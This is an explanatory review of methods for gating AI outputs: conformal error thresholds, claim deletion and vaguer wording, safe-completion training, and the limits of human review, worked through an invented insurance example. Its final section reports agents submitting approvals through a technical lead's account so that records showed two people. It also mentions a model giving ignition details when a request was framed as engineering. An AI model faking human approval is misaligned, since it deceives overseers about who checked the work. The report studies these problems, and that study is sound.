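The simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2k), where k is the number of released examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Kotte sets δ at 10%. Trying many thresholds would normally make a false pass more likely. Here, the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it first accepts the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ.

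The margin shrinks from 27 percentage points for 20 released examples to 5 points for 600. To certify a 5% target with this margin, the insurer would need about 600 released examples with no errors. The strictest thresholds usually release the fewest examples, so a scan that starts with a threshold releasing only 20 may fail immediately. The insurer could require several hundred released examples for every threshold it tries, provided it fixes that number before looking at the labels.

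Kotte tested the procedure on six open models with 3 to 72 billion weights and eight datasets for tasks such as finding names in text and answering trivia questions. With error targets from 5% to 20%, the simple margin certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the better of two tighter methods certified 80. Certification was rare mainly because the models made far more errors than the targets allowed. Over five random splits of the data, the simple margin certified 261 combinations, and only one of them exceeded its target on the test examples.

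### The least a gate must withhold

When a model's error rate is above the target, simple arithmetic limits what any gate can do. Let m be the share of all outputs that are faulty, a the target for released risk and w the share that the gate withholds. Among released outputs, at most a share a may be faulty. Among withheld outputs, at most all are faulty. So

m ≤ a(1 − w) + w

and therefore

w ≥ (m − a) ÷ (1 − a)

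Kotte calls this the abstention floor. A gate reaches it only if every output it withholds is faulty and the released risk equals the target.

Alpay and Alpay's 900 answers show how far a real checker can be from the floor. Of those answers, 302 were faulty, or 33.6%. The plainer prompt, which asked only whether the evidence supported each statement, had a released risk of 9.3%. A perfect checker could reach the same figure by withholding

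(0.336 − 0.093) ÷ (1 − 0.093) ≈ 27%

or 241 answers, all of them faulty. The plainer prompt withheld 459, or 51%, and 198 of those were acceptable. The gap varied by task.

| Task | Faulty before the check | Released risk | Floor for that risk | Actually withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering questions | 16.7% | 4.8% | 12% | 45% |
| Summarising articles | 22.3% | 6.9% | 17% | 32% |
| Turning data into prose | 61.7% | 26.0% | 48% | 76% |
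| All | 33.6% | 9.3% | 27% | 51% |

On question answering, the checker withheld more than three times the minimum share needed to meet the target, so a better checker could release many more answers at the same risk. On data-to-prose tasks, even a perfect checker would have to withhold 58% of outputs to bring released risk to 9.3%, so the insurer would do better to improve the model or its documents. A better checker brings the withheld share closer to the minimum, but only fewer faulty drafts or a looser target can lower that minimum. In Kotte's test on names in newspaper articles, the minimum for a 10% target was 36% with a 3-billion-weight model and 16% with a 72-billion-weight one.

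In the invented example of the insurer's 1,000 drafts, 10% were faulty and the strict gate withheld 40% to reach a released risk of 2%. Even a perfect checker would have to withhold about 8% to meet that target. If outdated documents raised the share of faulty drafts to 30%, this minimum would rise to about 29%. The insurer can calculate the minimum from a labelled sample before it spends anything on a new checker, and should do so separately for each type of question.

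### When the data change

A threshold that worked on last year's questions may fail on this year's. Without using new labels, Kotte applied thresholds set on newspaper articles to social media posts or Wikipedia text, and thresholds set on trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The gate missed its target of 10% released risk in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two it released almost nothing.

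The models made errors on 40% to 84% of the new data, so the floor ranged from 33% to 82%. The result shows that a guarantee obtained on one kind of data does not apply to another. Because the changes in the data were severe, the result does not show how often a threshold would fail after a modest change.

Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each output, and it missed the target in 14 of 16 runs at every step size. This is weaker evidence against adjustable thresholds than it seems, because the rule as Kotte writes it lowers the threshold after a released error, which makes the gate more lenient when it should become stricter. In half of the runs, the method withheld 10% of outputs or less, far below the floor.

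A third method met the target in all 16 runs. It withholds any output whose release risk it cannot certify, and it learns whether each output was faulty, including those it withheld. On easier data it still released between 65% and 97% of outputs. Kotte proves that no method can give such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it learns only about the outputs it releases.

The insurer is unlikely to label every draft, but its specialists could label a random sample of both released and withheld ones. That would not provide the same guarantee, but it would reveal a rise in faulty drafts. The insurer should also recalculate the floor and the threshold when a new plan year begins or the document library gets a large update. Drafts that rely on the ownerless document can't help set the threshold, so the insurer still needs the owner check for those.

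### Comparing two versions

A version gate has to decide whether a new version is worse than the old one, even though both results come from a limited set of test cases. AGO treats each version's true pass rate as unknown and starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k passes in n cases, its estimate follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, which becomes narrower as n grows. AGO draws random pass rates from the two distributions and counts how often the new version falls short by more than the set margin:

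regression risk = Pr(new rate < old rate − 0.03, given the test results)

If the test covers several types of question, AGO estimates each type separately and combines the estimates, by default weighting each type by its share of the test cases. If the insurer wants to know how customers will fare, it should instead weight each type by its share of real traffic.

A stricter profile starts manual review at a regression risk of 40% instead of the default 50%, and both profiles block at 80%. Zeloni and colleagues compared AGO with a naive gate that promotes a new version if its observed pass rate is no more than three points lower. Suppose the insurer's old version passed 90 of 100 cases, all of one type. AGO's formula gives these results:

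| Cases the new version passes | Naive gate | Regression risk | AGO, default | AGO, stricter |
|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| 88 | Promote | 41% | Promote | Manual review |
| 85 | Do not promote | 66% | Manual review | Manual review |
| 82 | Do not promote | 84% | Block | Block |

Zeloni and colleagues then simulated versions that were five points worse, unchanged or five points better, using 20 to 200 test cases and repeating each combination 1,000 times. The naive gate promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, and AGO's stricter profile promoted 22.2% to 35.1%.

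The stricter profile also held back more unchanged versions. With 200 cases, it blocked or sent to review 23.8% of them, while the naive gate declined to promote 17.9%. With 20 cases, the figures were 48.6% and 40.3%.

AGO's default profile promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, which was no better than the naive gate. This is expected because regression risk reaches 50% at an observed drop of about three points, which is also the naive gate's cut-off. The stricter profile's benefit therefore seems to come mainly from its lower limit for review. A naive gate that tolerated a drop of only one or two points might do equally well. Testing this would require comparing the two gates at settings where they hold back the same share of unchanged versions.

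The simulation also used only 121 random draws for each estimate of regression risk, so an estimate near 40% could easily be off by four or five points by chance. In the insurer's example, an error that size could determine whether a version with 88 passes goes to a person. More draws would fix this with little extra computation, but they would not make up for a small test set. With 100 test cases, the stricter profile still promoted about 30% of the versions that were five points worse.

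## Narrowing an output instead of refusing it

The insurer's gate stops the sentence "your plan covers the treatment" because nobody maintains the policy document behind it. If the gate withholds the whole draft, the customer also loses the parts she could still use, such as the name of her plan, so the insurer should first consider whether a narrower reply would do. There are four ways to narrow a reply.

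| Kind of narrowing | What happens to the insurer's draft |
|---|---|
| Dropping claims | It names her plan but no longer mentions coverage |
| Making claims less specific | It says that plans like hers often cover treatments of this type |
| Limiting recipients or uses | It goes to a benefits specialist instead of the customer, or to the customer for information only |
| Releasing a marked draft | It goes out with a notice that nobody has approved it yet |

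Researchers have run experiments on dropping claims and on making them vaguer. Restricted and provisional release appear mostly in design proposals.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A threshold on whole answers releases or stops a draft as a unit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold on single claims instead. Their method has five steps:

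1. **Split.** A language model breaks the draft into small, independent claims.
2. **Score.** Each claim gets a score for how likely it is to be true. In the version that worked best, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
3. **Calibrate.** People label the claims in n earlier drafts as true or false. For each draft, the operator notes the score of the highest-scoring false claim, sorts these n scores from low to high, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the accepted chance of error.
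4. **Delete.** The gate removes every claim in the new draft that does not score above this threshold.
5. **Merge.** A model turns the remaining claims back into prose without adding anything.

If the new draft comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked with theirs. So with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold is high enough to remove every false claim in the new draft.

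Suppose the insurer labels nine old replies, and the highest-scoring false claim in each scores 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.46, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. For an 80% target, the threshold is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.62. For a 90% target, it is the ninth, 0.81. The table applies both thresholds to a new draft with invented scores.

| Claim | Score | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---:|---|---|
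| You belong to the Silver plan | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| The plan covers the treatment | 0.78 | Keep | Delete |
| Your doctor must request authorisation first | 0.58 | Delete | Delete |
| You will pay $40 | 0.35 | Delete | Delete |

For a 95% target, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method deletes everything. The insurer would need at least 19 labelled replies before the method could keep any text at that target.

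The 80% version tells the customer that her plan covers the treatment but leaves out the authorisation she needs. Even if both remaining claims are true, she may have to pay the whole bill.

Deleting claims can't replace the check for an owner either. The assistant would probably retrieve the same document for each of its five extra answers, so a claim from it would score high even if the document had lapsed.

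Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, hand-labelling its answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about a quarter to 80%, and around half of the claims were kept. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth of the claims. The guarantee holds on average over all questions, so answers on one subject can be much less reliable than the target.

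### Blank answers that count as correct

An answer with no claims left has no false claims, so it counts as a success under this method. Rehman and Yeh (2026) show how much this can matter in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. They had a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, search Wikipedia and answer 60 questions from each of three collections. They then repeatedly split each set in half, choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table shows their averages for the Google questions, converted to results per 100 questions.

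| Target | Answers with every claim supported | Answers with an unsupported claim | Blank answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deletion | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

By its own measure, the method succeeded on about 98 of every 100 questions with a 95% target, but only 15 of those produced a usable answer. Of the non-blank answers, about 89% had every claim supported, which is below the target. The 80% target looks much better because it halved the number of faulty answers and lost few good ones. On trivia questions, the method kept 51% of answers at the 95% target.

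These figures probably overstate how much output a well-built system would remove. The score measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, and a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it. With only 30 labelled examples, the 95% threshold was the highest score of any false claim, so one odd example could raise it enough to blank many answers. GPT-6 Luna itself labelled which claims the evidence supported, so some labels may be wrong.

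Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee also fails when the drafts change. When they set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding a similar share of false claims to the labelled examples restored the target but left many more answers blank. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims about as well as much larger general-purpose models.

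### Claims that depend on other claims

Deleting a claim can remove the basis for a later one. In one geometry problem, claim-by-claim deletion kept a step that equated two expressions for a slope but removed one of the expressions. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, set a stricter standard for such cases. They call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge.

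To meet this standard, a model draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, the method deletes the doubtful claims and every claim that depends on them. The operator calibrates the threshold on whether the whole remaining set is sound. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims.

The shortened solutions also helped the model write more accurate full answers. GPT's original answers had an error rate of 28%. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues set a 5% error target and asked the model to complete the shortened solutions, the error rate was 10% with the coherent versions and 26% with the claim-by-claim versions.

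The method suits reasoning better than lists of facts. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and sometimes circular, because facts such as a person's birthplace and profession do not follow from each other. GPT-4o, which generated the graphs, also did poorly with long solutions.

The insurer's reply contains a short chain of dependent claims that its staff could write out by hand. The coverage statement depends on the document being in force, so if nobody can support that claim, the coverage statement must be removed too.

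*Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for releases made up of several linked files, contains a similar rule. If a gate blocks one part, it must also block everything built on that part, unless someone removes the dependency and validates the remainder again. The remainder needs a new list of contents and new hashes, and the blocked claim must not remain in a summary, a cached view or an image caption. Otherwise, the insurer's customer might see a phone notification that reads "Treatment covered" above a reply that no longer includes that claim.

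A dependency graph might not keep the authorisation requirement in the output, because the requirement limits the coverage statement and the statement does not follow from it. The insurer therefore also needs a rule that keeps or removes a claim and its conditions together. The easiest way to do this is to treat "the plan covers the treatment if your doctor requests authorisation first" as one claim with one score.

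### Vaguer claims

Deletion is of little use when the answer is a single claim, such as a date, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes the claim less specific instead. The system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. It then builds a set, starting with the most common answer and adding the groups closest to it. If most answers to a question about Brexit give 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016. Another model then writes a statement that fits the answers in the set and excludes the rest. A larger set produces a vaguer statement, and the system uses labelled questions to determine how large the set must be to reach a target accuracy.

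In tests on two question sets, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the method made a small Llama model more accurate than GPT-4o. That comparison favors the small model, because a vague answer is easier to get right than an exact one. The method also did better than asking the model to be less specific, which tended to make it replace names with "someone".

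Vagueness can also remove everything the reader wanted. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims for different levels of confidence. At a middle level, it reduced the date in "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to the year. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

The system makes a claim vaguer only when the sampled answers disagree. If all 100 answers about the customer's coverage came from the same lapsed document, they would agree, and the system would leave the claim unchanged.

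### Training a model to give a safe partial answer

OpenAI has trained models to narrow their answers on dangerous topics, rather than narrowing outputs at a gate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company built into GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

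Under safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples to choose one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail
- a refusal with a short reason and useful alternatives

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

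Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.7 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so the model learns to give the overview. OpenAI changed its content policy to match, replacing the test of whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing with a test of whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm.

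Yuan and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts that could serve good or harmful ends and by 10 on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many ways, the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30%.

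The remaining failures were also milder. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biological risks, 14.7% could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But in the smaller models, safe-completion training made responses slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

OpenAI's automatic helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so part of the measured gain on malicious prompts comes from how the scale is defined. The human comparisons are better evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgment and did not see OpenAI's policy.

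Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, produce similar behaviour without retraining by adjusting the activations of small Llama and Qwen models during generation. The adjustment first pushes the response towards a refusal, then gradually shifts it towards a safe alternative. Kwon and colleagues report more constructive responses to harmful requests and little loss on ordinary tasks. They also measure leakage, the share of offered alternatives that are themselves unsafe. If 80% of responses offer an alternative and 5% of those alternatives are unsafe, then 76% of all responses offer a safe one.

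A gate that narrows outputs should also check whether the remaining text leaks what it removed. The insurer's gate might delete "the plan covers the treatment" but keep "you will pay $40", which implies the same thing.

Safe-completion training does not replace that gate. The model narrows its answer as it writes, which leaves no record of what it omitted and doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is safe. The training also addresses dangerous content, not whether anyone can vouch for a policy document.

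### Restricted and provisional release

A gate can also keep the text unchanged and restrict who receives it. Sending the full draft to a benefits specialist makes sense because she can look up things the customer can't. Limiting how people use a reply is harder, because the customer may not notice a line saying that the reply is for information only, and no software can stop her from acting on what she has read.

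Software can enforce such a limit on other software. Miao and colleagues built a system for releasing model weights that marks each release as pending, provisional or active. Other programs cannot use a provisional release, which becomes active only after a period in which others may challenge it. Similarly, the insurer's booking system could reject an unconfirmed reply offered as proof of coverage.

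A draft marked as unapproved works best when the recipient's job is to finish checking it. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that AI-drafted text should show where it came from, flag unsupported claims and remain editable until the radiologist signs it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system that marks missing details as unresolved when it drafts scientific papers. Until the author supplied the address of the project's code, the draft could state only that the instructions were intended to be openly available.

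Many workers already treat AI text as provisional. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, uses the term "release work" for the effort of making a draft safe to send to a client. One financial consultant cross-checked every response before using it. Participants found that AI saved them time only if they could make its drafts safe to send, so estimates of the time saved by provisional release should account for the time spent checking.

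Unlike the radiologist, the insurer's customer is poorly placed to check the reply, because she has neither the insurer's records nor the right to decide what her plan covers. Labelling it "draft, not yet approved" would leave that check to her. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes a stricter gate for automated scientific work that suits her case better. Any verdict other than approval blocks that version, and the system then corrects or withholds it.

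### When narrowing supplies someone who can answer

Narrowing a reply changes what the insurer asserts, and so what someone has to answer for. The table compares five replies to the customer. The document date is invented.

| Reply | Can anyone answer for it? |
|---|---|
| "Your plan covers the treatment." | No, because nobody knows whether the document is in force |
| "Your plan probably covers the treatment." | No, because nobody knows how probable it is |
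| "Plans like yours often cover treatments of this type." | No, if it relies on the same document |
| "We can't yet confirm whether your plan covers the treatment. A policy document dated March 2024 lists it. Please call the benefits desk before you book." | Yes, if the desk can find out |
| "We can't answer this here. Please call the benefits desk before you book." | Yes, if the desk can find out |

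Vaguer wording may make a claim more likely to be true, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for it. The reply that quotes the dated document, however, makes claims that someone at the insurer can check. A specialist can read the document, see its date and establish that nobody has confirmed it, without knowing whether it is in force. The head of benefits could approve this wording once for every document that has no manager, and a fixed rule could then check the quotation and the date in each reply.

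Quoting a source is not enough by itself. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, distinguish naming a source from showing that it supports a particular statement. They also cite a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues, which found that up to 57% of citations in the systems examined did not reflect what the model had relied on. Ozturk and Aydiner add that inspectable evidence helps reviewers, but that the people authorised to decide remain accountable, rather than the system.

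The contact matters even more than the quotation. If the benefits desk consults the same ownerless document, the customer gets the same doubtful answer from a person by phone. The desk needs the authority to give a binding answer, another way to establish coverage, such as asking whoever designs the plans, and enough time to reply before the customer needs the treatment. The insurer can test this by sending the desk a few such questions and checking the replies.

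### What a shortened answer leaves out

Deleting claims from a reply can make it misleading even if every remaining claim is true. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 answered a request about John Estes by listing four people with that name and noting that it could not tell which one the user meant. After the deletions, the reply mentioned only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes and his years of birth and death. A reader looking for a different John Estes would not learn from it that there were others.

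In another example, the method removed every claim about an athlete called Luis Guillermo Rivera. The reply contained a notice that the model was uncertain and a recommendation to use a search engine. That answer is less informative than the one about Estes but less misleading, because the reader knows something is missing.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure, sufficient correctness, that detects some of these losses. It is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to work out the right answer to the question. A conditional version includes only answers that were sufficient before deletion, so it isolates the damage that deletion does. A reply that names only the customer's plan would not count as sufficient.

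Neither version tests whether the remaining text leads the reader to a false conclusion. The insurer could test this by showing the full draft to one group and the narrowed reply to another, then asking both whether they would book the treatment. If more people would book after reading the narrowed reply, it has probably lost a condition or a warning. Sentence order could matter too, because a customer who first reads that a document lists the treatment may stop there. The reply in the table therefore begins with what the insurer can't confirm.

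### When only withholding is left

Narrowing is worth trying when part of a draft is useful and someone can answer for it. The following criteria for withholding the whole draft are a proposal that nobody has tested. Any one of them would be enough:

- Nobody can answer for what would remain.
- What remains doesn't help with the question, or it suggests an answer that nobody can support.
- The gate can't keep a claim together with its conditions or warnings.
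- The useful part is itself the dangerous part, as with instructions for making a weapon.
- The reply is safe only for certain recipients or uses, nobody can enforce that limit, and a mistake would be serious.

To assess who can answer for a reply, the insurer could use Shintani's scale, which grades release authority from 0 to 4. At 0, nobody has clearly identified a responsible person, or people accept the AI's output as final. At 1, a person nominally reviews the output, but their authority is vague. At 3, a named person or team has documented authority to accept, reject, revise and release it. The insurer could require at least 3 for every reply about coverage, including narrowed ones. This part of the scale covers only authority, so the insurer would have to check capacity separately.

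Under these criteria, whether the insurer should narrow or withhold its reply to the customer depends on what the benefits desk can find out. If the desk can establish coverage within a day, the insurer can send the reply that quotes the document and tells her to call before booking. If the desk has only the same document, the insurer should withhold the whole draft, including the quotation, because she would have no way to resolve the doubt it raises. The gate should then open a task for someone to find out whether the document is in force, and tell her when to expect an answer.

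The notice she receives in the meantime should state that the insurer has not yet established whether her plan covers the treatment, and give her a number to call if she can't wait. If it says only that the assistant cannot answer, she may assume that the plan excludes the treatment.

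## Human approval and its limits

Unlike an automatic check, the insurer's benefits specialist can phone whoever designed the plan and has the authority to approve a reply. Whether she uses these advantages on a particular draft depends largely on how much time she has and what her screen shows.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those clinicians had presumably been at the appointment and could compare the note with what they remembered. Even so, omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

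Software engineers also report that review works best when they have something to compare the output with. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Manji's own company, a London startup where coding agents write much of the software, and reports a survey of its two other engineers. One said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the code, such as extreme input values, and added little when the engineer just read the code "like a model would". The other ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic checks had passed. Two engineers are a very small sample, but their point applies to the insurer. The specialist repeats the automatic judge's work if she only compares the reply with the policy document, but she adds a new check if she asks the plan's designer whether the document is in force.

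### When drafts outrun the reviewer

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval becomes a formality once more drafts need approval each day than a person can properly check.

Suppose the assistant writes 400 coverage drafts a day and a proper check takes six minutes. A specialist with six hours a day for this work can check 60. G is therefore 400, H is 60 and G ÷ H is about 6.7, so the insurer would need seven such specialists. If it has only one and she must approve every draft, she has 54 seconds for each.

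While G is no larger than H, she can examine every draft and answer for it. As G rises above H, she has less time for each one. Past some ratio of G to H, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, she can no longer work out why a reply is right or how it could be wrong. Her work becomes "ritual review", in which she still signs but no longer understands what she is signing. In 54 seconds she can see that the automatic checks passed and that the reply reads well.

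Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the company can always run more agents, that a person must approve each decision separately, and that managers prefer speed to depth. Better tools or training can raise H or τ, but under these assumptions G eventually overtakes them. Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure H, τ or G, and they argue only that τ exists.

Their least certain claim is that checking stops working abruptly at τ. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a smoother assumption in a mathematical model of review queues. If a reviewer spends time r on a draft, the probability that it still contains an undetected error is

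p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ is the probability that remains however long the review takes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose 10% of the insurer's drafts are faulty, a six-minute check lowers the share to 2%, and no check could bring it below 1%. The formula then gives about 7.5% after 54 seconds. The table compares the specialist's options for a day's 400 drafts.

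| How she spends six hours | Faulty replies sent, smooth model | Faulty replies sent, if a 54-second check finds nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 54 seconds on every draft | 30 | 40 |
| Six minutes on 60 random drafts, none on the rest | 35 | 35 |

If the smooth model is right, she will stop more errors by looking quickly at every draft. But if the change is abrupt, as Romanchuk and Bondar argue, she should check fewer drafts and check each one properly. The insurer could find out which model is right by timing reviews of drafts with known errors. Even if quick looks stop more errors, they may not give her enough understanding to answer for any single reply.

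An experiment that tested AI reviewers, but not people, gives some support to partial checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts with planted errors and could look up a limited number of facts. With one lookup it caught 32% of the faulty drafts, with three it caught 48%, and with nine, enough to check every line, it caught them all. A single random lookup would have caught about 15%, so the model was fairly good at choosing what to look up.

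People also appear to become more lenient when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. This may be a rational response to the workload rather than laziness. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue does best by checking fewer drafts, and checking those less closely, because every minute on one draft delays all the others.

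### Why more checks can mean less reading

After a bad reply gets through, the insurer naturally adds another automatic check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can make the specialist's approval less meaningful. Each new check adds a green mark to her screen but gives her no more time. She can read a green mark in a second, while a policy document takes minutes, so she relies more on the marks. Eventually she may stop opening the document, and H itself falls because she no longer routinely sees the evidence she would need.

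This argument also has no measurements behind it, and the extra checks may still be useful. A good check may stop many faulty drafts, so the insurer could send fewer wrong replies even if its specialist understands less of what she approves. The effect probably depends on how the insurer uses the check. The specialist has fewer drafts to read if the check withholds faulty ones before they reach her, but a check that only marks drafts gives her another reason not to read them.

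Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested part of this claim in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a review that they believed was automated and that named every planted problem.

| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
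|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| A review naming every problem | 100% | 57 minutes |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them found few others. They mostly stayed on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who started without a review. They were also no more confident in their reviews than the developers who started without one.

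The experiment therefore supports the claim that automatic findings draw attention away from everything else, but it doesn't show that people catch fewer errors as a result. The developers also had no queue to clear. Current models find far more than GPT-4 did, and the third row suggests a better automatic review leads to a better final one. In that case, the improvement comes from the automatic review and the person adds little. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automatic findings only after they have inspected the code themselves.

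### When the machine is wrong

People tend to accept an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

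| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI product, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they think is automated, not how a real tool performs in a clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice did. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and the specialist is in that position when nobody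 maintains the policy document.

Many laws rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---:|---|
| No significant decision made solely by a machine, or safeguards if one is | 20 | A rubber stamp can satisfy it |
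| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual components rarely help |

Those components are the power to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information. Green finds evidence against relying on each. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Police in London could reject a facial recognition system's matches, but they judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust the advice more when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

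Green also reports a counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Someone can look up whether a plan covers a treatment, so the specialist could do better than those judges if she has time and a reliable source.

Research suggests that professionals do not simply send whatever AI drafts they receive. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, reports that use was similarly low in real clinics and that nearly all drafts needed editing.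 Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work. These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, which an approver with 400 drafts in her queue can't do. The figures also measure use and editing, so they don't show how many errors remained in the messages clinicians sent.

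Studies of code review also record much more about activity than about missed errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 15.4% of the merged changes written by agents had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. People may have read the rest without leaving a comment.

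*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop inspecting code altogether, because an agent can consider the whole file, its tests and its history together, and is equally thorough at any hour. This is a good argument for letting agents search for defects, and it has become stronger as models have improved. But even a better agent would lack the authority to settle the plan's terms.

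### Approvals that no person may have given

An approval under someone's name may not mean that they saw the output. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests that agents had written, 57.63% had recorded reviews from automated agents only, 8.08% from people only, and the rest from both.

Manji's company required a second person to approve every change to its main code. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes (excluding routine updates by a bot) had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them, or 27%, rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had at least helped to write them, although the record for each showed two people.

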